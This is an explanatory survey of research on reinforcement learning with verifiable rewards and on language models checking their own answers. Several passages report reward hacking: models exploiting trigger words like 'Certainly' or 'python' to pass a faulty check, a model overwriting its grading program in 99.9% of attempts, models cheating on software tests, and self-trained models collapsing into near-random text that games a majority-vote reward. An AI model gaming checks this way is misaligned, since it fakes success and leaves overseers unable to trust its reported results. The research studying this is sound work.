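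Systematic errors in a check can have a much larger effect, because a model can learn to produce whatever triggers them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a check they had deliberately altered. When the check rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect check. When it accepted answers that were only close to correct, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. Nearly every answer then earned the full reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

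In two other versions, the check accepted any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before calculations that were mostly sound, but they stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they wrote Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% with an unaltered check, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

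This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. The model doesn't have to intend to cheat. If a few early answers happen to contain the trigger, they get higher rewards than the others, and training makes similar answers more common. A trigger can therefore take over from a few answers, though it has no effect if the model never produces it. This makes the check's initial error rate a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues found that complete collapse was possible even when the false positive rate was very low at first.

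Systematic errors do not always lead to hacking. In one programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on separate problems barely changed and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common. In another experiment, a model that could overwrite its grading program ended up doing so in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems. Models also cheat on tests in real software work, and researchers have measured how often they do so.

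### New ability or more reliable ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, an effect often called *sharpening*. To distinguish the two, they compare the model's performance before and after training, with one attempt per problem (pass@1) and with many (pass@k for a large $k$). If RLVR only sharpens, pass@1 should rise, but pass@k for a large $k$ should not.

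Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RLVR-trained models with the original models on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using several model families of up to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

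A made-up example shows how both can happen. Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 45%. But the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky answers. Answers in the American mathematics competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct, and reports that RLVR then helps at every $k$. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 school-level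 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

A theoretical argument also supports sharpening. If a model never produces a correct answer to a problem, training has no success to reinforce, and in Rad and colleagues' equations a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. But their equations treat each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on easier problems can help with harder ones. Success rates are also rarely exactly zero. If training raised one from one in a million to one in three, the model would technically have been able to solve the problem before training, but it would have succeeded too rarely for users to notice.

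Longer training may also give different results. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a study of prolonged training called ProRL found that models kept learning to solve new problems on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others. *What Broke & Why* (2026) says ProRL used more training steps, a broader range of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model that limits how far training can move the model. Because these changes were made together, it is hard to tell which mattered. Yue and colleagues' evidence is strong for the ordinary recipes they tested, but it doesn't establish a limit on RLVR in general.

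### Improvement from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most surprising evidence for sharpening. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five rewards and tested it on MATH-500, where it had scored 49.4% before this training.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
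| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss gives the model no information about which ones are right, so its improvement must have come from something it had already learned. The results did not hold for most other models. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when the reward was wrong or random. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards worked clearly better than the others.

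Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can explain only part of the improvement. If accuracy had stayed the same for each type of answer, using code every time would have raised total accuracy to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points, but the actual gain was 21.4.

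Another part of the gain may come from formatting. Chen and colleagues gave the same untrained model credit if any boxed expression in its response was correct, and it scored 64.5% on MATH-500. After training with correct rewards, it scored 77.5%, close to the 78.5% in Shao and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different settings, but the comparison suggests that much of the 29-point gain came from presenting answers in a form the grader could read. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly object that several studies, including Shao and colleagues', measured gains from unusually low starting scores.

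It is still unclear how random rewards change a model in a consistent direction. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, text with a probability of 1% is no longer reinforced once it reaches 1.2%, but text with a probability of 90% never reaches its limit, which would be 108%. Random rewards therefore tend to favour what the model already does often. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes instead that random rewards cause the model to recall memorised answers. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that the MATH-500 test problems were in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

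Neither explanation seems complete. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model could not have memorised. They took two versions of an OLMo model, one from before a training phase with more specialised data and one from just after that phase began. They trained each version 16 times on the same stored answers and random rewards. When the earlier version had written the answers, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. The result therefore depended on what the model had already learned, as well as on the rewards and answers.

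The later version's best run went from 13.5% to 80%, a much larger gain than the average. But someone had to test the runs to identify the best one, and that test supplied the information about correctness that the rewards lacked.

### Results from 2026

Several recent studies support the view that ordinary RLVR mainly sharpens. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why*, the original model solved 20 of 30 problems when given 64 attempts at each, and the trained model solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer training run as a result. Thirty problems are too few to settle the general question.

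Totals like these can hide changes in both directions. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with standard GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the original model could solve and gained 5.4% that it couldn't. Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the original model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, while a larger number of others were lost. They argue that this happens because training effort goes to problems the model can already solve some of the time. A problem solved once in eight attempts has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%, so more practice can barely raise it, but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

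When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the original model's. Their method gave wrong answers a reward of −1 without comparing them with the group average, which let the model learn to avoid its usual mistakes. The result is good evidence that a check alone can increase how many problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts.

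Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding help from a teacher model. In each round, they selected 20 problems that their model solved rarely or not at all, trained it on the teacher's solutions, and then used RLVR. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher supplied new methods, the result is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from checked answers alone.

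The effect of RLVR may also depend on how the model was trained beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR at different stages. On school-level problems, RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when they had first trained the model to imitate worked solutions, and they conclude that this imitation causes the narrowing. However, Yue and colleagues found narrowing in language models for mathematics that had skipped that step, though it often appeared only beyond 32 attempts.

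In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed another billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more problems out of 128. They also trained simple classifiers to detect arithmetic mistakes from the model's internal activity. These worked about equally well at every stage, so the model's internal signal of its mistakes apparently did not become clearer.

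Together, these studies suggest that ordinary RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, and that it can add new ones when training concentrates on problems near the limit of what the model can do. These findings may not apply to the largest commercial systems. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters.

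Greater reliability can also make new tasks possible. If a task has 20 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 90% of steps right will complete the task 12% of the time, while one that gets 99% right will complete it 82% of the time. The loss of variety matters most to someone with a reliable check and enough compute for hundreds of attempts, who may do better with the model as it was before this training.

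## How well models judge their own answers unaided

RLVR needs an answer key or a test suite. Someone who asks a model an ordinary question usually has neither, but can ask the model to review its own answer. Several studies in 2023 reported that this improved answers, but later experiments traced much of the improvement to other causes.

### Early experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. Two of their tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

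| Model and test | First answer | After two reviews | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 36.5 | – |

Self-review lowered accuracy in every row. Some earlier studies had used the answer key as in the last column, which prevents the model from replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept about three-quarters of its GSM8K answers. When it changed one, it more often replaced a right answer than corrected a wrong one. Stechly and colleagues add that the key helps especially on multiple-choice tests, where even a very simple program will find the right option if it can keep guessing until someone stops it.

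Another reported gain from self-review was due to better instructions. In a writing task with required content, the review prompt had explained the task more fully than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the full explanation into the original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-review lowered the score to 75.1%.

The harm from self-review depended on how the prompt was worded. Llama 2's score on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 43.5% after one review with a prompt asking for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% with a plainer request to verify the answer. GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, fell from 91.5% to 90.0% after two reviews, a loss of three questions out of 200, and lost only one question with the plainer request. The experiments are good evidence that self-review did not improve these models' reasoning, but weaker evidence that it hurt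 the best of them.

Stechly and colleagues found one task where GPT-4's self-checks helped. In Blocksworld, the solver must list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. Checking its own plans raised GPT-4's success rate from 40% to 55%. Mystery Blocksworld poses the same kind of problem but replaces the familiar words with unrelated ones, so an action might be called "succumb". Self-checking lowered the success rate on this version from 4% to zero. GPT-4 accepted 131 of 155 correct plans in ordinary Blocksworld but only 3 of 103 in Mystery Blocksworld. A conventional program checks both versions the same way, so GPT-4's checking evidently depended on familiar wording.

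GPT-4's verdicts also did not always follow from its reasoning. Given Game of 24 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but labelled only 79.1% as correct. External checks worked much better. When Stechly and colleagues repeated the question until a program accepted the answer, up to 15 times, GPT-4 solved 28% of the Game of 24 puzzles, compared with 3% when it checked itself. In Blocksworld it solved 68%, and 87% when the program also reported the first error in each failed plan.

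### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a general measure of how much a model can gain from its own judgments. Suppose that a model answers question $x$ many times with accuracy $a(x)$, and that the answers it judges favourably have accuracy $b(x)$. The *generation-verification gap* is the average improvement over all questions:

$$\text{gap}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[b(x)-a(x)\right].$$

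Verifier gain instead pools the accepted answers to all questions, so easy questions count for more. In the earlier example, where the solver was right 58% of the time on half the problems and 2% on the rest, verifier gain was 36 percentage points, but the generation-verification gap was 17. The gap is a better guide for a user who needs an answer to every question. It can also use graded scores, for example by keeping the top fifth of the answers to each question.

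A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also calculate a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement, $1-a(x)$.

One study tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, sampling 128 answers to each question. The smallest models gained almost nothing from their own judgments. On mathematics problems, with some ways of asking for a judgment, the relative gap grew steadily with training compute. This suggests that self-checking improves with scale, at least in models of that generation and type.

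The kind of question mattered too. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41.5% of the time and gained less than 0.3 points, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't confirm it by rereading its answer. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the same model's accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. Smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing on these puzzles, although checking a grid takes only a few comparisons.

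Song and colleagues also trained models repeatedly on answers the models themselves had approved. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. As with RLVR, pass@k rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. Song and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unable to recognise rare correct answers.

### Many answers and many checks

Zhao and colleagues got much better results from self-checking by using far more compute. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 answers to each question and judged each answer up to 50 times. Before each judgment, it rewrote the answer as a formal-looking proof, with a theorem and supporting lemmas. If the best-scoring answers were nearly tied, the model compared them in pairs. The table shows how many questions it answered correctly.

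| Test | Questions | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Self-checking 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH | 500 | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 63 | 75 | 97 |

Zhao and colleagues found that, on questions for which the model had produced at least one correct answer, accuracy rose as they added more answers to choose from. They had expected the choice to become harder, since there would be more wrong answers to reject. They call this effect *implicit scaling*. Their explanation is that some correct answers skip steps or contain minor slips, and a larger pool is more likely to include one that is clear and complete, which the model can recognise more easily.

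This does not contradict the earlier failures, because the model had an easier task. It only had to score a correct answer above the wrong ones, not revise an answer. In the earlier example, where one answer in 200 was correct, that answer scored 98% and the highest-scoring wrong answer scored 76%. A check that accepted any answer scoring above 50% would have accepted both.

Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME test used only 15 questions. The full procedure would have cost about $650 per question at the prices of the time, although discarding weak answers early reduced this to about $200. Other models did poorly when asked for a single judgment on difficult examples left over from these experiments. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69%.

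### Checking other models' answers

Lu and colleagues examined whether models check other models' answers better than their own. They tested 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. These were 3-SAT, Sudoku, matrix multiplication, two sets of mathematics problems, and four tests of scientific, social or everyday knowledge. For the main comparison, 21 of the models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models in other families.

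Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other model families. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate checkers overall, but they gained no more from checking themselves. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own family. Training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35 points on average, but reduced what they gained from checking themselves and increased what other families gained from their checks.

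These comparisons don't prove that models have special difficulty with their own mistakes. Verifier gain depends on the solver, and a strong solver's answers leave less room for improvement. When a strong model checks other families, it also sees answers from weaker solvers, whose mistakes may be easier to spot. The families are also not entirely separate, because the study's "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models retrained on answers from DeepSeek-R1.

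Lu and colleagues also measured how similar different models' solutions were in wording and content. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

### Missed opportunities on AIME

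In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested newer models on 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight answers to each problem and then chose one by its own judgment. At least one of the eight was correct for 54.7% of the problems, but the model chose a correct answer for only 41.9%. On 11 problems, it had written a correct answer but chose a wrong one.

To judge the result fairly, we need to know how well the model would have done with a single attempt. The *headroom* is the difference between that accuracy and pass@8, and the recovered share is

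$$\frac{\text{accuracy of chosen answers}-\text{accuracy of one attempt}}{\text{pass@8}-\text{accuracy of one attempt}}.$$

Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time. Judging its own answers therefore added about 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%.

Jain concludes that the problem gets worse as models improve, because the stronger solver left more correct answers unchosen. With only two models, this could easily be due to other differences between them. A stronger outside checker improved GPT-5.4-mini's choices by 3.5 points and a weaker one worsened them by 2.3, but these differences correspond to just three and two problems, respectively.

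### Shared errors or earlier checks

There are two main explanations for why self-checking adds so little. The first is that a model that misunderstands a problem while solving it is likely to misunderstand it again while checking. The second, suggested by Lu and colleagues, is that reasoning models have already checked their work while solving, so another check has little left to find. As evidence, they cite phrases such as "let me check", which appear in nearly all of Qwen3's answers but in very few answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the models that gained more from self-checking.

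*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for shared errors by having six models judge the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, including answers they had written themselves. The models did not know who had written each answer. After adjusting for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each solver's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the checker's own. A model that accepted half of the comparable errors from others would therefore accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

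When the models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time, so a tendency to agree with an answer they have seen is probably not the main explanation. These were small models, and their task is poorly suited to self-checking. Confirming that a scan shows a fracture requires seeing the same detail as finding the fracture, whereas a model can often check the solution to an equation by substituting it back.

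The evidence from mathematics is more mixed. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human experts graded each step of proofs that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for difficult competition problems. Gemini was worse at finding errors in its own proofs than in the other models' proofs, as the shared-error explanation predicts. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to find.

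Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. On average, 14 models without reasoning training corrected it 64.5% less often when it appeared in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference, so the models often knew enough to correct the mistake but didn't.

However, Tsui had chosen those mistakes. In a test with errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them when they were presented as the user's. The models may have missed the rest because they lacked the same knowledge that they had needed to answer correctly. If so, neither asking them to look again nor attributing the answer to someone else would help.

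If checking is already part of solving, the checks inside an answer should correct many errors. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching a possible answer. The models usually confirmed that answer, and in most cases less than 2% of these later passages changed a wrong answer to a right one. This counts against the idea that phrases such as "let me check" signal effective checking. But the finding leaves out corrections the models made before their first answer, and when that answer was right, there was nothing to correct.

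Both explanations can be true, because a model may check its work while solving and repeat the same mistake in that check. The shared-error explanation has stronger experimental support, but checking while solving might still explain why reasoning models gain less from a separate check than older models do. Researchers could test this directly by preventing a reasoning model from checking while it solves, then measuring whether a separate check helps more.

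Different models also share errors with one another. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is roughly

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. A second model can therefore catch some errors the first would miss, but each additional model helps less.

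### What is known about newer models

Newer models judge mathematics much better than their predecessors. In *Hard2Verify*, weaker models approved nearly every step, right or wrong. On whole proofs, GPT-4.1 scored 59% and GPT-5 scored 90%, with accuracy on correct and incorrect proofs weighted equally. Even 90% is too low for a search in which correct answers are rare. The three models that wrote the proofs were also right more often when checking their own steps than when writing them. This is a modest standard, because a checker that approved every step would be right exactly as often as the solver. To exceed it, a model has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

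Small models still seem to gain little from checking their own answers. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, and a simple self-check improved none of them on GSM8K. One model's score fell by 15.5 points, though many of the other losses were too small to distinguish from chance. A check by a more capable model, Gemini 3 Flash, was also unreliable, accepting up to 89.5% of one Gemma model's wrong answers.

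None of these unaided tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it is not clear how well those models judge their own answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a related experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Before attempting each of 100 research conjectures, the model estimated its chance of solving it, and the researchers compared the estimates with the outcomes. This tests whether a model can predict which problems it will solve, but a model could do that well and still overlook a flaw in a finished proof.

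Models now often check their work with tools, which is a different task from judging it unaided. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten AI agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The agents almost always checked their first complete solution, for example by writing and running tests. They detected 61% of the wrong solutions, and only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct. Even so, the work they did after that first solution raised their accuracy by an average of 25 points.

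## Training models to check their own work

Ordinary RLVR rewards a model for correct answers but not for judging its answers accurately, so models may check their own work poorly just because they haven't been trained to do it. If developers know which of a model's solutions are correct, they can ask the model to judge each one and reward accurate verdicts. Some developers have also tried training without that knowledge, using the model's own judgment as the reward.

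### Grading proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and grades mathematical proofs in ordinary language. No answer key can score such proofs, and a proof assistant can't read them until someone translates them into a formal language. The training had four stages:

1. **A grader.** An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a pool of 17,503 contest questions. Mathematicians scored a sample, giving 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A model then learned to criticise a proof and score it, earning more the closer it came to the mathematicians' score.
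2. **A second grader.** The first grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. Mathematicians therefore scored the criticisms too, and a second model learned to do the same. Its score became part of the first grader's reward.
3. **A solver.** The solver wrote a proof, then criticised and scored its own work.
4. **Repetition.** The solver's new proofs, which were harder to grade, became training material for the next grader.

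If the grader gives a proof the score $s$, the solver gives it $s'$, and the second grader gives the solver's self-criticism the score $m$, the solver's reward is

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|).$$

The table shows the reward when the self-criticism is sound ($m=1$).

| Grader's score | Solver claims 1 | Solver claims 0.5 | Solver claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
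| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

When a proof fails, the solver gets some reward for admitting it and none for claiming success. A correct proof always earns much more than a failed one, so the solver can't do well by writing bad proofs and grading them accurately.

People supplied the grading criteria and the scores for proofs and criticisms. In the early rounds, they also labelled new proofs, using the grader's criticisms as a guide. In the last two rounds, software did this labelling instead. The grader criticised each proof several times, and the second grader voted on whether the reported flaws were real. A proof received a low score if enough confirmed criticisms supported that score, and full marks if no criticism held up. The developers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment.

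For each of the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the criticisms, stopping when one passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

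The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. Before this training, the solver tended to label its proofs correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. This is good evidence that training can greatly improve self-checking, although the three contests had only 24 problems in total, and the results don't separate the effect of training from that of checking 64 times.

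### Learning to solve by learning to check

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) compares two ways of training the same small Qwen2.5 models on the same mathematics problems. One version earned rewards only for correct answers, and the other only for correctly judging its own answers, which a program had already compared with an answer key. The second version judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so it couldn't succeed by always giving the same verdict.

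The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests and average answer length in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| Model size (parameters) | Trained to solve | Length | Trained to check | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

The models trained only to check solved about as many problems as those trained to solve, and their answers were shorter. Training to solve barely improved the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions, from 45.6% to 46.0%, while training to check raised it to 62.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training to solve raised this accuracy by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points gained from training to check. The claim that practice at solving doesn't improve checking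 may therefore apply mainly to very small models.

Training a model to check may improve its solving because the model detects its mistakes earlier. Chen and colleagues gave models partly finished solutions containing deliberate errors, and the model trained to check recovered more often than the others. But the comparison may also overstate the benefit of training to check, because the runs that trained models to solve seem to have been weak. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% on MATH-500 after training to solve, whereas Pan and colleagues list 73.8% for the same model with no further training. The two tests used different settings, so this gap is only a reason for caution.

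Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three sizes.

### An answer and a verdict together

Pan and colleagues' method, FABSVer, trains a model to solve a problem and judge its solution in a single response. The reward is 1 for a correct answer that the model approves, 0.5 for a correct answer that it rejects, 0.25 for a wrong answer that it rejects, and 0 for a wrong answer that it approves. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 244 hours of processor time, compared with 384 for RISE, an earlier method that handles the two tasks separately.

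After ordinary RLVR, this model solved 41.7% of problems on average across five tests, and 46.6% of its verdicts were right. Approving every answer would have been almost as accurate. After FABSVer, it solved 44.1% of problems, and 73.7% of its verdicts were right. We can gauge how well it tells right answers from wrong ones by comparing it with a checker that always gives whichever verdict is right more often on each test.

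| Test | Problems solved | Verdicts right | Right if the verdict never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.4% | 88.3% | 77.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 41.0% | 70.1% | 59.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| AMC 2023 | 53.1% | 76.9% | 53.1% |
| Minerva | 35.4% | 47.5% | 64.6% |
| Average | 44.1% | 73.7% | 68.1% |

The model clearly learned to tell correct answers from incorrect ones on three of the tests. On AIME, its score of 85.8% is no better than it would have got by rejecting every answer, and on Minerva it did much worse than if it had rejected every answer.

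The reward also encourages lenient verdicts. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, approving it earns $p$ on average, and rejecting it earns $0.5p+0.25(1-p)$. Approval pays better whenever

$$p>0.5p+0.25(1-p),\quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac13.$$

The model therefore earns the most reward by approving an answer even when it is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right. DeepSeek's formula favors approval only when a proof has a better than one-half chance of being correct, assuming that a proof is either perfect or worthless and that the self-criticism scores equally well in both cases. Someone who needs 99% of approved answers to be correct would want a reward that punishes false approval much more heavily.

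Pan and colleagues also found that early in training, the model approved nearly all of its own answers. Its verdicts became more accurate because more of those answers were right. It learned to recognise its errors only after its progress at solving problems had slowed.

### Majority vote as the reward

All these methods depend on an answer key or expert scores. To do without them, several groups have treated a model's most common answer as if it were the key. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 15. In eight attempts, the model answers 15 three times and makes the same slip five times, answering 12. The GRPO calculation then gives these advantages:

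| Answer | Attempts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.29 |
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | −0.77 | +0.77 |

When the majority answer to a problem is wrong, training a model by majority vote rewards that answer and penalizes the correct one, so the error becomes more common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves that if the majority answer stays the same throughout training, its probability approaches 100%, whether or not it is right.

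Average accuracy can still rise. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to each of ten problems, one right and one wrong. It gets seven of the problems right 60% of the time and the other three right 40% of the time, for an average of 54%. If training makes it always give the answer it used to give most often, the average rises to 70%, but the model can no longer solve the other three.

Real training runs have often improved at first and then failed. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the majority among 32 of its own answers to each problem. On two sets of competition problems, the best results matched those of training with an answer key. On DAPO, a set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then collapsed, even as the reward jumped. The model had begun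 to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question, which earned the reward because its answers agreed with each other. They suggest stopping before the collapse, but finding that point requires a small set of problems with known answers.

He et al. tried five rewards based on a model's confidence or on how often its answers agreed with each other, and tuned each one carefully. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 training steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding confidence in each word led to repetition. When they trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, it usually became more certain of the answer it already preferred. Its preferred answer changed from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, on only three of them.

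### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Collapse also depended on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, models trained on 32 or 128 problems did not collapse, but those trained on 512 or more did. In one run, they chose 32 problems for which nearly all the majority votes were wrong, and the model still improved on separate tests.

Training on one problem can change a model's answers to others, because all the problems share the model's parameters. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that in a training step that combined many problems, a problem's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them.

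Wrong votes therefore do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of correct rewards, the direction of the update did not change. When they reversed the same share using a rule based on answer length, the direction was badly distorted. The difference between random and systematic errors also matters when a faulty external check supplies the reward. Training with an answer key still gave better final results than training on votes.

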